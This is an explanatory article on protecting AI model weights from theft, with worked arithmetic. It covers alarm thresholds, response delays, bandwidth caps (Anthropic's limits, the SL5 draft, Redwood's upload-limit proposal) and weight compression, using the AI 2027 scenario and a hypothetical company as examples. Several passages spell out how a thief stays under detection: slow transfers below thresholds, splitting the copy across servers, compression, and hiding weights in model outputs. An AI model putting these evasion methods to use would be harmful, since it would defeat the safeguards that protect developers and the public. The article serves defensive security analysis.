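Hugging Face needed about two days to detect the agents in its production systems. In that time, a thief could copy an 800 GB model over a 37-megabit-per-second connection, and data centres often have connections hundreds of times faster. No confirmed theft of a large model from a private registry shows how well an alarm would work against a copy made at full speed, but the AI 2027 scenario describes such a theft in enough detail to check the arithmetic.

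AI 2027 is a fictional account of how AI might develop, which Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published in April 2025. In the story, Chinese intelligence steals the weights of Agent-2 in February 2027. Agent-2 is the best model of an invented American company called OpenBrain. The authors chose how fast the theft happens and whether it succeeds, so the story provides no evidence about how well real alarms work.

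### Twenty-five servers in under two hours

The thieves take Agent-2 from the servers that run it, using the credentials of an insider who may be willing, coerced or unaware. The operation goes roughly like this:

1. The thieves use the insider's administrator rights to take over about 25 servers.
2. They extract encryption keys through a side channel, meaning information that hardware gives away unintentionally, such as how long an operation takes.
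3. They start a routine update of the weights, or wait for one, and copy the weights as they arrive.
4. Each server sends about 4% of the model, roughly 100 GB, out of the data centre at just under 1 GB per second.
5. The pieces travel to China by several routes, and the thieves decrypt them there with the stolen keys.

Each piece takes about two minutes to transfer out, and the whole theft takes less than two hours. AI 2027 calls these thefts smash-and-grab, although the thieves split and slow the transfers to try to hide them.

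The scenario's website now gives about 3 TB for the whole model, but 25 pieces of 100 GB make 2.5 TB. The version of *AI 2027* on the AI Alignment Forum gave the size as 2.5 TB and described it as 5 trillion parameters at half precision. Half precision normally means 16 bits, so 5 trillion parameters would take up 10 TB. The mistake makes little difference to the defender, because each server could send its share of 10 TB in under seven minutes.

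Larkfield's alarms would do badly against this theft. The servers are supposed to hold the weights and the update is routine, so the registry's logs would show scheduled machines receiving a scheduled version. The download alarm doesn't fire for scheduled downloads, and without a download alert there is nothing to link to the outbound traffic. Even if Larkfield stopped requiring that link and applied its 100 GB limit to each server's outbound traffic alone, the alert would fire just as that server finished sending its piece of the weights.

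"AI 2027" puts the data centre's outbound capacity at around 100 GB per second and argues that slowing each server's transfer avoids a major spike. Whether it does depends on how many servers send at once. If all 25 sent together, they would use up to a quarter of the capacity for about two minutes, which ought to be visible in a minute-by-minute chart. If they sent one after another, they would use 1% of it for 50 minutes, which still fits into two hours. In a daily total, 3 TB is less than 0.04% of what such a connection can carry. A defender would do better to measure each server's outbound traffic every minute, because a machine that answers questions in text has little reason to send 1 GB per second to an outside address.

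In AI 2027, the thieves get OpenBrain's weights even though the company detects the theft. An AI agent that monitors traffic notices an anomalous transfer early one morning and alerts the company's leaders, who tell the White House. However, in the scenario's technical account, the thieves either fool or disable live monitoring. Both passages can be true if the alert came too late, but AI 2027 doesn't say how long it took.

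### The two-month test

In *Security Forecast*, a supplement to the scenario, Dean (2025) uses a test that gives attackers far more time. A company meets a given security level if it has a 95% chance of preventing an attacker of that level from stealing its best model's weights in under two months. Dean takes the attackers from RAND's five levels but rates the protection of weights separately from that of algorithmic secrets, the techniques behind the models.

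For a 4 TB model, two months means 2 TB a month:

2,000,000,000,000 bytes × 8 ÷ 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 6.2 million bits per second

A rate of 6.2 megabits per second is slower than many home connections and comes to 67 GB a day, so a thief sending steadily at that rate from one machine would never reach Larkfield's 100 GB limit. Dean's table of required rates starts at 0.5 TB a month for the end of 2024 and peaks at 5 TB a month, or only about 15 megabits per second, in April 2027, when he expects the largest models to take up 10 TB.

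RAND's third security level is protection against criminal syndicates and insiders. Dean thinks the main challenge in reaching it is restricting high-bandwidth connections out of data centres. A limit of 1 gigabit per second would rule out the scenario's two-minute transfers but still leave about 160 times the capacity needed to steal 2 TB a month. Insiders are a separate difficulty, since Dean assumes that around 1,000 employees at the leading American companies could work with weights in late 2024, whereas RAND would let no more than 20 people make a full copy.

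The scenario fits this emphasis poorly. OpenBrain has reached the third level by mid-2026, yet data can still leave its data centre at 100 GB per second the following February. AI 2027 explains in its footnotes that OpenBrain keeps some fast connections open even after the theft, because data centres that train a model together have to exchange weights quickly. By May 2027, OpenBrain has closed enough of the others that a repeat would take over three months. For the 10 TB successor to Agent-2, that limits a thief to about 10 megabits per second.

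Algorithmic secrets are much harder than weights to protect by counting bytes. Dean's test for them uses a leak of 1 kB, a tenth of the most important 10 kB of recent insights. He says this is around a million times less data than 2 TB of weights, but it is 2 billion times less. An employee could memorise the kilobyte or send it in a short email.

### Transfer times

The time a copy takes follows from the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

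transfer time in seconds = size in bytes × 8 ÷ speed in bits per second

The table applies this to Larkfield's 800 GB model and the 3 TB Agent-2. These are minimum times, since a connection rarely delivers its full speed to one user.

| Connection speed | 800 GB | 3 TB |
|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 64 seconds | 4 minutes |
| 10 gigabits per second | 11 minutes | 40 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.8 hours | 6.7 hours |
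| 100 megabits per second | 18 hours | 2.8 days |
| 10 megabits per second | 7.4 days | 28 days |

If a thief first shrinks the weights from 16 bits to 4 bits each, all the transfer times in the table fall by three quarters. Sending from several servers at once shortens the transfer only if they don't share a bottleneck. Ten servers can copy an 800 GB registry in about a minute if each has its own connection of 10 gigabits per second, but if they share one such connection, they still need about 11 minutes.

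### From the hundredth gigabyte to the block

An alarm with a 100 GB threshold can't fire before 100 GB has left, and more delays follow. A router reports a long connection at intervals, so the latest bytes appear only when the current interval ends. The record then has to reach the system that searches the logs, where most rules run on a schedule. Somebody may have to check the alert before a firewall or administrator cuts the connection.

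Google's log of download sizes can lag a read by up to 75 minutes, and Splunk's rule for large outbound transfers runs once an hour. Routers that issue interim records every two minutes are much quicker. The table shows the longest delay at each step in two hypothetical setups, one built for speed and one that a company might easily end up with.

| Step | Fast arrangement | Slow arrangement |
|---|---|---|
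| Router finishes its interim record | 2 minutes | 10 minutes |
| Record reaches the log system | 1 minute | 15 minutes |
| Rule runs again | 1 minute | 60 minutes |
| Analyst checks the alert | No check before the block | 20 minutes |
| Firewall cuts the connection | 1 minute | 10 minutes |
| Total | 5 minutes | 1 hour 55 minutes |

These are worst cases. In Larkfield's investigation, the block came about two minutes after the hundredth gigabyte. But a thief who can choose when to act may well get the worst case, so a company should plan for it.

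The amount lost before the block is

data lost = threshold + speed × delay

with the speed in bytes per second. The company stops the theft only if this is less than the size of the model. In terms of time, the condition is

transfer time > time to reach the threshold + delay

The right-hand side is the total response time. The next table applies the condition to the 800 GB model.

| Connection speed | Longest delay that still stops the copy | Lost with a 5-minute delay | Lost with a delay of 1 hour 55 minutes |
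|---|---|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 56 seconds | 800 GB | 800 GB |
| 10 gigabits per second | 9.3 minutes | 475 GB | 800 GB |
| 1 gigabit per second | 1.6 hours | 138 GB | 800 GB |
| 100 megabits per second | 16 hours | 104 GB | 186 GB |
| 10 megabits per second | 6.5 days | 100 GB | 109 GB |

The fast arrangement stops copies made at up to about 19 gigabits per second, and the slow one at up to about 0.8. But below 9.3 megabits per second, a thief takes less than 100 GB in any 24 hours, so the alarm never fires.

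An incomplete copy may still be valuable. If a tenth of the model is enough, as RAND advises organisations to assume, Larkfield has to cut the connection before 80 GB has left, and its current threshold is too high. With a 20 GB threshold and a five-minute delay, it would lose about 58 GB at 1 gigabit per second. At 10 gigabits per second, 375 GB would leave during the delay alone, so no threshold would help. A lower threshold also causes more false alerts, which is a serious drawback when each alert cuts off a machine before anybody has checked the alert.

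An earlier warning would help more. In Larkfield's investigation, the download began 66 minutes before the upload, so acting on the download alert alone would have gained the company about an hour. Agent-2's thieves trigger no download alert, but they must take over the servers and extract the keys before they can send anything readable. If all 25 servers send at once, the transfer takes about two minutes, so nearly all of the operation could come before it. An alert on an unusual administrator login or an unscheduled update might arrive in time, unlike an alert on outbound traffic. Either alert would be harder to design because the thieves use valid credentials and a routine update.

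### Alerts that arrive after the weights have gone

If the transfer takes less time than the response, the alert serves only as a record of the theft. For the 800 GB model, this happens at speeds above 1.8 gigabits per second if the response takes an hour, 74 megabits per second if it takes a day, and 2.5 megabits per second if it takes a month.

Dean forecasts that the American government learns of the theft within a month. He based this on a January 2025 poll in which ten participants in a security forecasting session put the chance of discovery in under a month at 46.9%, and he raised that figure because he expected closer government involvement by 2027. Ten people's guesses are weak evidence, and they were estimating when the government would find out, which could happen through spies as easily as through an alarm. Their estimate still gives roughly even odds that the government would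 know within a month, but few connections out of a data centre are so slow that copying the weights would take that long.

A late alert still has some value. In the scenario, the White House adds military and intelligence staff to OpenBrain's security team, and the company closes most of its external connections. The President also orders cyberattacks on DeepCent, the leading Chinese AI company, but the attacks do no serious immediate damage, and nobody gets the weights back. Changing the encryption keys wouldn't help because the thieves already have the keys to their copy. If they had taken only encrypted files, and the keys were still safe when the alert came, destroying every copy of those keys could have made the stolen files unusable.

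An alarm that always fires too late to stop a theft could still limit a thief to one model. In the scenario, Chinese intelligence expects it may manage only one theft, because OpenBrain will notice and tighten its security. The intelligence leaders therefore have to choose between stealing Agent-1 early and waiting for a better model.

### Would a state steal this way?

Readers of the scenario have doubted that a state with spies inside the company for years would need such a conspicuous theft. It could copy the weights slowly, or collect the model's answers and train its own model to imitate them. The second technique, called distillation, involves far less data and none of the weight files.

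The scenario's premises partly answer both suggestions. OpenBrain updates Agent-2's weights every day, so a thief who copied a little each night from the running servers would end up with pieces of different versions. Slow copying would work only from a saved version that stayed available for weeks. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 from the public, so outsiders can't query it, although a spy with internal access could. In a race decided by a few months, a copy that takes two months to arrive has lost much of its value. These answers depend on the scenario's fast pace and would not apply to a model that a company sells unchanged for a year.

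Other readers thought it naive to assume that China would succeed only once. One author replied that the choice had been a toss-up. The team chose a single theft because OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another much slower and harder, and because China was only two or three months behind and would gain little from a second. A commenter who had reviewed the scenario before publication thought it more likely that China would steal a later model as well. He had become less optimistic about upload limits because developers were getting more from further training of smaller models and because compression might go further than he had thought. Smaller models and greater compression would also shorten the transfer times above.

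The premise that a state will try to steal weights is less controversial, at least among security workshop attendees. At one workshop in November 2024, 21 of 27 poll respondents agreed that a state would most likely steal an American company's most advanced weights before 2030. The poll did not cover how the theft would happen or whether an alarm would go off in time.

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), published by the scenario authors' own organisation, AI Futures Project, put progress on the scenario's quantitative measures at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. That average concerns the speed of AI progress and doesn't show whether the security forecast was right. The theft is set in February 2027, so nobody could grade it yet. The researcher Rohin Shah pointed out that the forecast has China's weights reaching the third security level slightly earlier than the story does. Dean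 acknowledged the inconsistency but considered it minor and left the figures unchanged.

AI Futures Project, the organisation behind AI 2027, later published another scenario on its blog, *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, in which China again steals Agent-2's weights successfully and without much subtlety. State of AI Report's *AI predictions for 2027* (2026) lists nine forecasts that its authors will assess in 2027, including the theft of a closed model's complete weights in an AI-led cyberattack.

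## Limiting outbound bandwidth: Anthropic's controls and the SL5 draft standard

After the theft in AI 2027, the fictional company OpenBrain closes enough of its fast connections that stealing a second copy of the weights would take more than three months. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, announced a milder version of this measure in May 2025, within two months of the scenario's publication. It said it had begun to limit how fast data could leave the systems that hold its weights.

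Limiting outbound bandwidth can give an alarm more time to detect theft, which is how Anthropic uses it. A low enough limit can also make theft too slow to be worthwhile, even if nobody notices it. The SL5 draft security standard, published in March 2026, aims to make theft this slow.

### Anthropic's limits of May 2025

Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the company's egress bandwidth controls as "preliminary". They were among more than 100 new security controls. Anthropic considered them more unusual and experimental than the rest, most of which followed the practice of other careful companies. If monitoring detects unusual bandwidth use, security systems can block the traffic. Anthropic expected to lower the limits over time, until even an attacker inside its systems would find it very difficult to get the weights out before someone noticed.

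Besides slowing a theft, setting a limit helps defenders learn what normal traffic looks like, because they must first find out what leaves the network and why. Anthropic reported that this work had improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a cluster at Larkfield sends out an average of 50 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 100 GB, because researchers copy datasets and results at any time. A theft of 100 GB would be one standard deviation above normal and would not stand out. If Larkfield moves the large transfers to a scheduled channel and limits everything else, the remaining traffic might average 2 GB a day, with a standard deviation of 1 GB. The same theft would then be 100 standard deviations above normal. A connection that runs at its limit for hours is also suspicious in itself.

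Exceptions can undo both benefits, since a thief needs only one unrestricted connection. Anthropic listed reducing exceptions and bypasses as remaining work on its controls.

Anthropic also requires employees who need access to weights to log in with a physical security key, give a reason and get a second person's authorisation at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically, so when downloads are matched against approvals, last week's permission doesn't cover a bulk read today.

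However, the rule applies to employees. A deployment system can't practically wait for human approval every time a machine restarts, so such a rule would probably not have stopped the copying on Vertex AI, where the researchers used a service account. Anthropic also uses decoys but did not disclose whether any are models.

### Thieves outside the scope

These controls belong to AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), a set of protections that Anthropic first applied to Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Its security measures aim to protect weights against most attackers, including criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies and state programs that attack many targets indiscriminately. They do not aim to stop "sophisticated insiders", about ten non-state groups with resources comparable to a state's, or states that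 specifically target Anthropic.

Anthropic defines a sophisticated insider as someone who has lasting access to systems that process weights, or who can request temporary access to them. The definition requires no particular skill, so any employee eligible to use the two-person approval system counts as one. Anthropic does not claim that the standard would stop such an employee from stealing weights, though the approval rule may still do so.

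Anthropic published neither its bandwidth limits nor the share of staged thefts that its monitoring caught. Outsiders would need to know the limit and the detection time to judge the protection. For example, if Anthropic took two days to notice a theft, as Hugging Face probably did to notice its intruders, a 3 TB model would be safe only if the limit were below about 139 megabits per second. If a tenth of the model were enough for the thief, the limit would have to be below about 14 megabits per second.

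### What Anthropic disclosed in 2026

Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) no longer described the limits as "preliminary". The company said they made the theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect, but again gave no numbers. Sophisticated insiders and states with new attack methods were still out of scope.

The report listed ten notable controls, and several address gaps that a bandwidth limit leaves. Anthropic blocks attempts to write weights to cloud storage outside its perimeter, which covers copies made inside a cloud provider. Privileged cloud accounts have to log in again every hour. Systems also block sensitive operations from unapproved network locations, so a thief can't simply use a stolen credential from another computer.

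Anthropic published a second risk report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blogger's summary, lists ten controls, again including egress bandwidth limits. Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten from the public version without saying which six, so readers can't tell whether these limits have a weakness that the company considers too sensitive to publish. This secrecy makes sense, since a thief who knew the exact limit could stay just under it.

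According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic also wrote that no developer of leading AI models, itself included, could currently withstand attacks by the most capable states and insiders. It expects defence to become harder because new computing capacity comes from providers whose security varies, and attackers are improving faster than defences. Anthropic also argues that its own safeguards make weights a more attractive target, because as it checks customers more strictly and makes its models harder to imitate from their answers, stealing the weights becomes the easier way to get an unrestricted model.

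### The dispute over cloud partners

Anthropic offers Claude through the cloud platforms of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so its security depends partly on theirs. In *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments*, Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, argued that weights are at most as secure as the company whose computers hold them. In the ASL-3 commitment of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), Anthropic had promised strong protection against corporate espionage teams. Habryka argued that such a team at a cloud provider could, with a senior executive's support, get physical access to the machines that run Claude. He concluded that Anthropic was probably breaking its commitment.

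A bandwidth limit would not rule out theft of Anthropic's weights from a provider's machines, because people who can open a machine don't need its network connection, and the provider may operate the equipment that enforces the limit. In its 2025 report, Anthropic required partners to have equivalent security and gave nine examples, such as audit logs and penetration tests. Limits on outbound bandwidth were not among them, though the list was not meant to be complete.

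Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, replied that the company applied ASL-3 protections without exception in every environment where it deployed models, including cloud platforms. He said he could not discuss particular partnerships. A colleague replied that the threat Habryka described was out of scope because the policy excluded sophisticated insiders, which he took to include people at partner companies with authorised access to weights.

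Habryka objected that almost everyone he had asked understood "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own staff. The colleague was not persuaded but said he would push for clearer wording. He later added that he considered partners' employees who could reach the machines but were not authorised to access the weights to be in scope, and that Anthropic was highly protected against them. He also said he did not know all the details of how Anthropic had checked its partners' controls.

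The factual question remains open because neither side published evidence about what a cloud provider's staff could take. Habryka himself thought an attempt unlikely, with perhaps a 6% chance that one of the three companies would consider it worth the risk within a year. His stronger criticism is that a policy that names corporate spies as a threat should make clear whether it covers spies at the companies that host the model. In its February 2026 report, Anthropic kept the same definition of a sophisticated insider and explained that it had dropped its policy's earlier lists of required controls as "overly rigid". This gives outsiders fewer specific promises to check.

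### A cap that works without an alarm

Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, proposed controls against the attackers that Anthropic excludes. Their draft is named after the highest of RAND's five security levels. It assumes an attacker with the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit project whose participants include AI companies, data centre operators and chip makers, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*. The task force wants AI companies to be able to reach this level by 2028 or 2029.

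Against such an opponent, the draft assumes that software defences and alarms may fail, so it places the weights in a "Weight Enclave", a separate network inside one building that contains only the systems that need direct access to them. The enclave sits within a larger SL5 network that has no connection to the outside world. Hardware at the enclave's boundary physically limits how fast data can leave, so an intruder with administrator rights could not raise the limit as they could one set in software.

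The draft does not specify the device. An earlier proposal, discussed below, called for an upload cable that physically can't carry data above a low rate, with splitters that feed several independent meters. If one meter is faulty or an attacker has tampered with it, the others still count the data.

The cap is meant to hold "even if attempts go undetected", unlike Anthropic's limits, which give monitoring time to work. Thiergart and colleagues still ask for bandwidth accounting, traffic analysis and regular tests that try to get data out. They leave the frequency of these tests and the size of the cap to be decided later.

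The design relies on weights being much larger than the outputs that need to leave the enclave. If they are not, the draft requires other controls. The assumption fails for fine-tuning adapters and secret training techniques, which are far smaller than model weights. The draft also lists research, software and model outputs among the assets to protect, but the cap does little to protect them.

### Two hundred kilobits per second

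The calculation is the transfer-time formula turned round:

cap in bits per second = size in bytes × 8 ÷ seconds the theft must take

For Larkfield's 800 GB model and a year of 31,536,000 seconds, this gives about 200 kilobits per second (kbit/s). At that rate, 2.2 GB can leave in a day, slightly more than the 2 GB that Larkfield's single research machine normally sends.

A year is an arbitrary choice. It suits a model that will be outdated by then, but a model that could help someone build a weapon may stay dangerous for longer. The cap must also be low enough for the smallest model worth protecting in the enclave, because a 30 GB model could be stolen in two weeks under the cap for the 800 GB model. With RAND's tenfold safety margin, that cap would fall to 20 kbit/s. It would have to fall further if an attacker could compress the weights, since there would be less data to send.

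The number of enclaves also matters. If Larkfield kept copies of the model in ten enclaves, each capped at 203 kbit/s, a thief who controlled all ten could take a different tenth of the model from each and finish in about five weeks. To make that theft take at least a year, Larkfield would have to divide the 203 kbit/s among the ten enclaves.

### Can users' answers fit through?

Redwood Research's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* argued for such a cap in 2024. Its author expected the basic idea to be well known already, but worked through the comparison it depends on, between the amount of text a model produces and the size of its weights.

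The argument starts from how companies divide their computing power between training models and running them. Chinchilla scaling, a well-known rule for training, recommends about 20 training tokens per parameter. If a company used far more computing power to run a model than to train it, it would probably do better to train a larger or better model. A model should therefore process no more than ten or a hundred times as many tokens in its lifetime as it was trained on, and possibly fewer. Most of those tokens are probably input from users, which doesn't count against an outbound cap.

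Redwood Research recognised that this reasoning works best for a company's most powerful model. Companies often train cheaper models on far more text than the rule recommends because they expect to run them heavily. Those models are smaller and produce more output, and both differences weaken the reasoning.

Larkfield's model has 400 billion parameters, so the rule implies 8 trillion training tokens. If the model also generates 8 trillion tokens for users over its lifetime, and a token of English text takes about 4 bytes, its output will total 32 TB, or 40 times the size of the weights. If that output isn't compressed, the assumption behind the cap is badly wrong for this model.

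The 2024 proposal therefore compresses the answers with the help of a second, weaker model whose theft would do little harm. One copy of the weak model runs inside the protected data centre and another outside:

1. The outer data centre receives a user's question and sends it in with an identifying number. If the answer involves random choices, it also sends the starting number for them.
2. The strong model writes the answer.
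3. The inner copy of the weak model predicts each token of the answer, and the system sends out only the information needed to correct those predictions.
4. The outer copy makes the same predictions, applies the corrections and recovers the full answer for the user.

This method, called arithmetic coding, uses about log₂(1/*p*) bits for a token to which the weak model gave probability *p*. A token with a 50% probability takes 1 bit, and one with a 93% probability takes about 0.1. Fewer bits therefore have to leave when the weak model imitates the strong one more closely.

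| Encoding | Size of 8 trillion tokens | Time to send at 203 kbit/s | Simultaneous answers at 50 tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text, 32 bits per token | 32 TB | 40 years | 127 |
| 1 bit per token | 1 TB | 15 months | 4,060 |
| 0.1 bits per token | 100 GB | 6.5 weeks | 40,600 |

The proposal's hoped-for figure was 0.1 bits, but its own experiment got somewhat below 1. Fabien Roger trained a large model on questions and answers, trained a smaller model to imitate it, and measured how well the smaller model predicted the larger one's answers. Compression improved as the models grew, but Redwood Research thought 0.1 bits unlikely without further measures, such as training the strong model to write more predictably. The test also used weak models that always chose the most likely token, so it is weak evidence about a modern model with more varied answers.

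The proposal's main example depends on whether each token takes 0.1 bits or 1 bit. In the example, a hypothetical GPT-6 with 100 TB of weights writes a short book for each of 8 billion people, or 800 trillion tokens in all. The books would take up 10 TB at 0.1 bits per token, a tenth of the size of the weights, but 100 TB at 1 bit, the same size as the weights. The example also assumes a very large model, about 64 times the size of Kimi K3's files.

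The proposal cited a statement by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. If a word is about one and a third tokens, sending that volume as plain text would take 49 megabits per second, over 240 times Larkfield's cap. Compressed to 1 bit per token, it would still exceed the cap at 1.5 megabits per second. It would fit at 0.1 bits per token, which takes 154 kilobits per second. Altman's figure covered all of OpenAI's models, and Redwood Research guessed that GPT-4 accounted for a tenth of it. A model with that share would fit under the cap at 1 bit per token.

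Text is also the easiest output to fit under the cap. A single 1 MB image would take up the whole cap for 39 seconds. Ordinary internet connections also send back small acknowledgements of the data they receive, amounting to very roughly 2% of the incoming volume. Receiving 10 megabits per second could therefore use up the cap before the model sent any output. The proposal assumed a purpose-built protocol to avoid this overhead.

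In practice a thief could not use the whole cap, because users would complain if their answers turned into nonsense. The thief would have to hide pieces of the weights in slight changes of wording or generate false traffic on a large scale. If these methods could use only 5% of the capacity, Larkfield could raise its cap to about 4 megabits per second and still expect a theft to take a year. But the guarantee would then depend on somebody noticing strange answers, and a hardware cap was supposed to avoid that kind of dependence.

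The proposal also suggests rearranging the weights regularly. Reordering the units inside a model doesn't affect its answers, as long as all the connections change with them. Pieces copied on different days would then not fit together unless the thief worked out how to restore the order.

The author, who did not claim to be a security expert, estimated about a 25% chance that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to break into the building, and about a 60% chance that they would at least be a useful line of defence. The estimates followed 30 to 50 hours of thought and discussion. They seem reasonable given how much depends on compression that nobody had yet achieved and on usage figures that only the AI companies have.

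The SL5 draft avoids part of the problem because its network has no connection to outside customers and is used for development, training and a company's internal use of its models. The draft predicts that the most valuable use of a leading model will be to automate AI research inside the company. That use also produces a lot of text, but much of it can stay in the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's intermediate reasoning before its answer leaves, or sending out only a plan for an experiment for less capable models outside the enclave to carry out.

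A bandwidth cap cannot stop an intruder from using a model without copying it. In the spring of 2026, contractors at companies that label data for Anthropic obtained a key that gave them access to models outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that nobody took any weights. But the contractors could query Mythos Preview for about two weeks, and its answers were small enough to pass any limit that allowed ordinary use.

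### The cost to research, copying and training

Under a 203 kbit/s cap, researchers would need 11 hours to send out 1 GB of results. The problem is worse for interpretability research, which studies the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. In a model with 100 layers and 16,384 two-byte values per layer, a single token produces 3.3 MB of this data, which would take over two minutes to send. These researchers would therefore have to work inside the enclave, where the draft permits only tested and digitally signed code. Redwood Research suggested a middle zone next to the protected machines, with its own upload limit, so that approved researchers could exchange large amounts of data with the model without sending it beyond that zone.

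The cap is designed so that an 800 GB copy of the model would take a year to pass through it, and the draft prohibits direct network links between enclaves. Larger transfers, including copies of the model for other sites, have to travel on encrypted drives. Delivery can still be fast, since a three-hour trip moves the model at an average of almost 600 megabits per second. Larkfield could keep making its 2,000 copies a day for machines in the same enclave, but it would need a courier to take each new version to every other site. The encryption keys would need as much protection as the drives, because network flow records would not show the theft of a drive in transit.

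Training one model across several sites is the hardest case. Chips that train a model together normally combine their results at every step, often within seconds, and each exchange between sites can be about as large as the model. Thiergart and colleagues mention exchanging updates once a day on physical drives, an idea they call speculative. If a training step takes ten seconds, each site would work alone for 8,640 steps between exchanges. They accept that multi-site training may be infeasible under their rules, and ask for evidence on whether encrypted long-distance links could be made safe enough to justify relaxing those rules.

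Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification* estimates that training would be at least 350 times less efficient when slow connections separate the groups of chips, and perhaps 1,000 times less efficient with adaptations of standard methods. The paper considers network limits for a different purpose, which is to make it hard to train a leading model on chips meant only for running models. An SL5 enclave can fill a whole data centre, so much more of the traffic would stay inside it, where the cap doesn't apply, and the loss of efficiency should be much smaller. A company that can fit its training into one building would avoid the loss altogether.

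The draft's acknowledgements include Anthropic's deputy security chief, OpenAI's security chief and a former security chief of Google DeepMind, with a note that contributors do not necessarily endorse the whole draft. Their involvement suggests the leading laboratories take the idea seriously but does not commit any of them to a cap.

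## Slow and compressed theft: experiments from 2025 and 2026

Outbound alarms and bandwidth caps depend on how many bytes a thief has to send. RAND advised planning for the theft of a tenth of the model's size, which left a margin for undiscovered techniques. Since then, researchers have measured how far weights can be compressed and looked for ways to detect thefts that a byte count would miss.

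### How far weights can shrink

In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (January 2026), Brown, Rivera and colleagues reported that a thief may be able to compress a language model's weights by a factor of 16 to 100 with little loss of quality.

The evidence is better for the lower figure. The main 16-fold result comes from a model with only 1.5 billion parameters, whose score on a broad multiple-choice test fell from 56.5% to 54.9%. Its weights went from 16 bits per parameter to 1.15, which is closer to 14-fold. A 7-billion-parameter model did much worse, with its score falling from 70.5% to 48.5% at roughly tenfold compression, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. The larger ratios are extrapolations. The highest, 160-fold, is for a 70-billion-parameter model whose compressed weights stayed numerically close to the originals, but the researchers did not fully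 evaluate how well the model still worked.

These ratios assume that the weights start at 16 bits per parameter. Larkfield stores its weights in that format, so 16-fold compression would reduce its 800 GB to 50 GB. DeepSeek-V4-Pro already uses little more than 4 bits per parameter, so compressing it to 1 bit per parameter would only reduce its 865 GB to about 200 GB. A defender who divided 865 GB by 16 would count the existing compression twice.

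The compressed model is 50 GB, half of Larkfield's 100 GB outbound threshold, so a thief could send all of it out in one night without triggering a linked alert. If a bandwidth cap made the full model take a year to steal, the compressed one would take 23 days.

The transfer would still be unusual for the machine that sent it. Larkfield's research machine normally sends out 2 GB a day, and in the test by Marchetti and colleagues, an extra 10 GB put a typical machine second among about 10,000. Compression is therefore a bigger problem for a threshold based on the model's full size than for a comparison with the machine's own history. Larkfield could also lower its threshold to 25 GB. If 1 in 50 harmless downloads then had a matching rise in traffic, up from 1 in 200, Larkfield would get 120 false linked alerts in 1,000 days instead of 30, and precision would fall from 2.6% to 0.7%.

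Brown and colleagues also tested three ways to protect the weights themselves. Training a model to resist compression made it only 3 to 10% harder to compress. Another defence, similar to Redwood Research's idea of regularly rearranging the weights, was weaker than it looked because the researchers could easily undo the changes in a single layer. Recovering a whole model this way was much harder.

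They preferred a forensic watermark, a signature in the weights that records where and when the owner made a particular copy. It took a tenth of a second to compute and survived further training in a test on one layer. They did not test it against deliberate removal. Larkfield could use a watermark to identify which of its 2,000 daily copies a thief had taken, but not to stop the theft.

### What compression leaves intact

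A thief who starts from the registry must still read the full files before compressing them. The file-store log would show all 160 files and 800 GB, however small the copy is when it leaves, and Larkfield's download alarm would still fire after the first 100 GB. Compression also takes computing work inside the company. Brown and colleagues left that work out of their calculations but acknowledged that a defender might detect it. Larkfield's analyst would have reason to check hours of heavy processing after an unapproved download, although a researcher's experiment could look much the same.

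A thief on a server that already holds the weights does not need to download them from the registry. The download alarm then does not go off, as in the AI 2027 scenario, and the server's outbound traffic is the only size signal left.

Larkfield can restrict that traffic to permitted destinations, and a gateway can check that every outgoing message answers a customer's request. But the machine must send answers, and an intruder who controls the machine also controls what the answers contain. Brown and colleagues assume that the defender has closed every other route, so stolen data can leave only in the answers.

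Brown and colleagues assume a service like GPT-4, with 3.6 TB of weights, and a thief who controls many customer accounts. If the service produces only text, stealing the full weights would take about 16 years, and stealing weights compressed 32-fold would take about six months. If each user also receives one image a day, the times fall to about 118 days for the full weights and less than 4 days for the compressed ones. Adding the daily image shortens the theft more than compressing the weights does. Brown and colleagues suggest keeping the servers that hold a language model's weights apart from the systems that send images, sound and video to users, so that the weights can leak no faster than the language model's own output allows.

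### The chance of escaping notice

Brown and colleagues estimate a thief's chance of success with a short formula. If the defender has a probability *p* of detecting the theft on any one day, and the theft takes *T* days, then

chance of escaping notice = (1 − *p*)^*T*

where *T* is the size of the compressed weights divided by the amount that leaves each day. Suppose the full weights would take 160 days. With 16-fold compression, the theft takes 10.

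| Daily chance of detection | Escape over 160 days | Escape over 10 days |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 85% | 99% |
| 2% | 4% | 82% |
| 10% | About 1 in 21 million | 35% |

Compression matters most in the middle row, where the thief would probably fail without it and succeed with it. At 0.1%, the value Brown and colleagues assumed, the thief would probably succeed either way. To limit the thief's chance of success to 5%, a defender would need a 1.9% chance per day of detecting the 160-day theft, but a 26% chance per day of detecting the 10-day one.

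None of these probabilities was measured, and the formula relies on two doubtful assumptions, that *p* is constant and that each day is independent of the others.

The chance of detection probably depends on how active the thief is, which Brown and colleagues concede their model ignores. If the daily chance of detection were proportional to the amount sent that day, a thief who worked half as fast would face half the daily risk for twice as long, and the total risk would hardly change. Compression would still help, because it reduces the total amount sent. If an alarm instead has a fixed threshold, a thief who stays below it faces no risk from that alarm, however long the theft takes.

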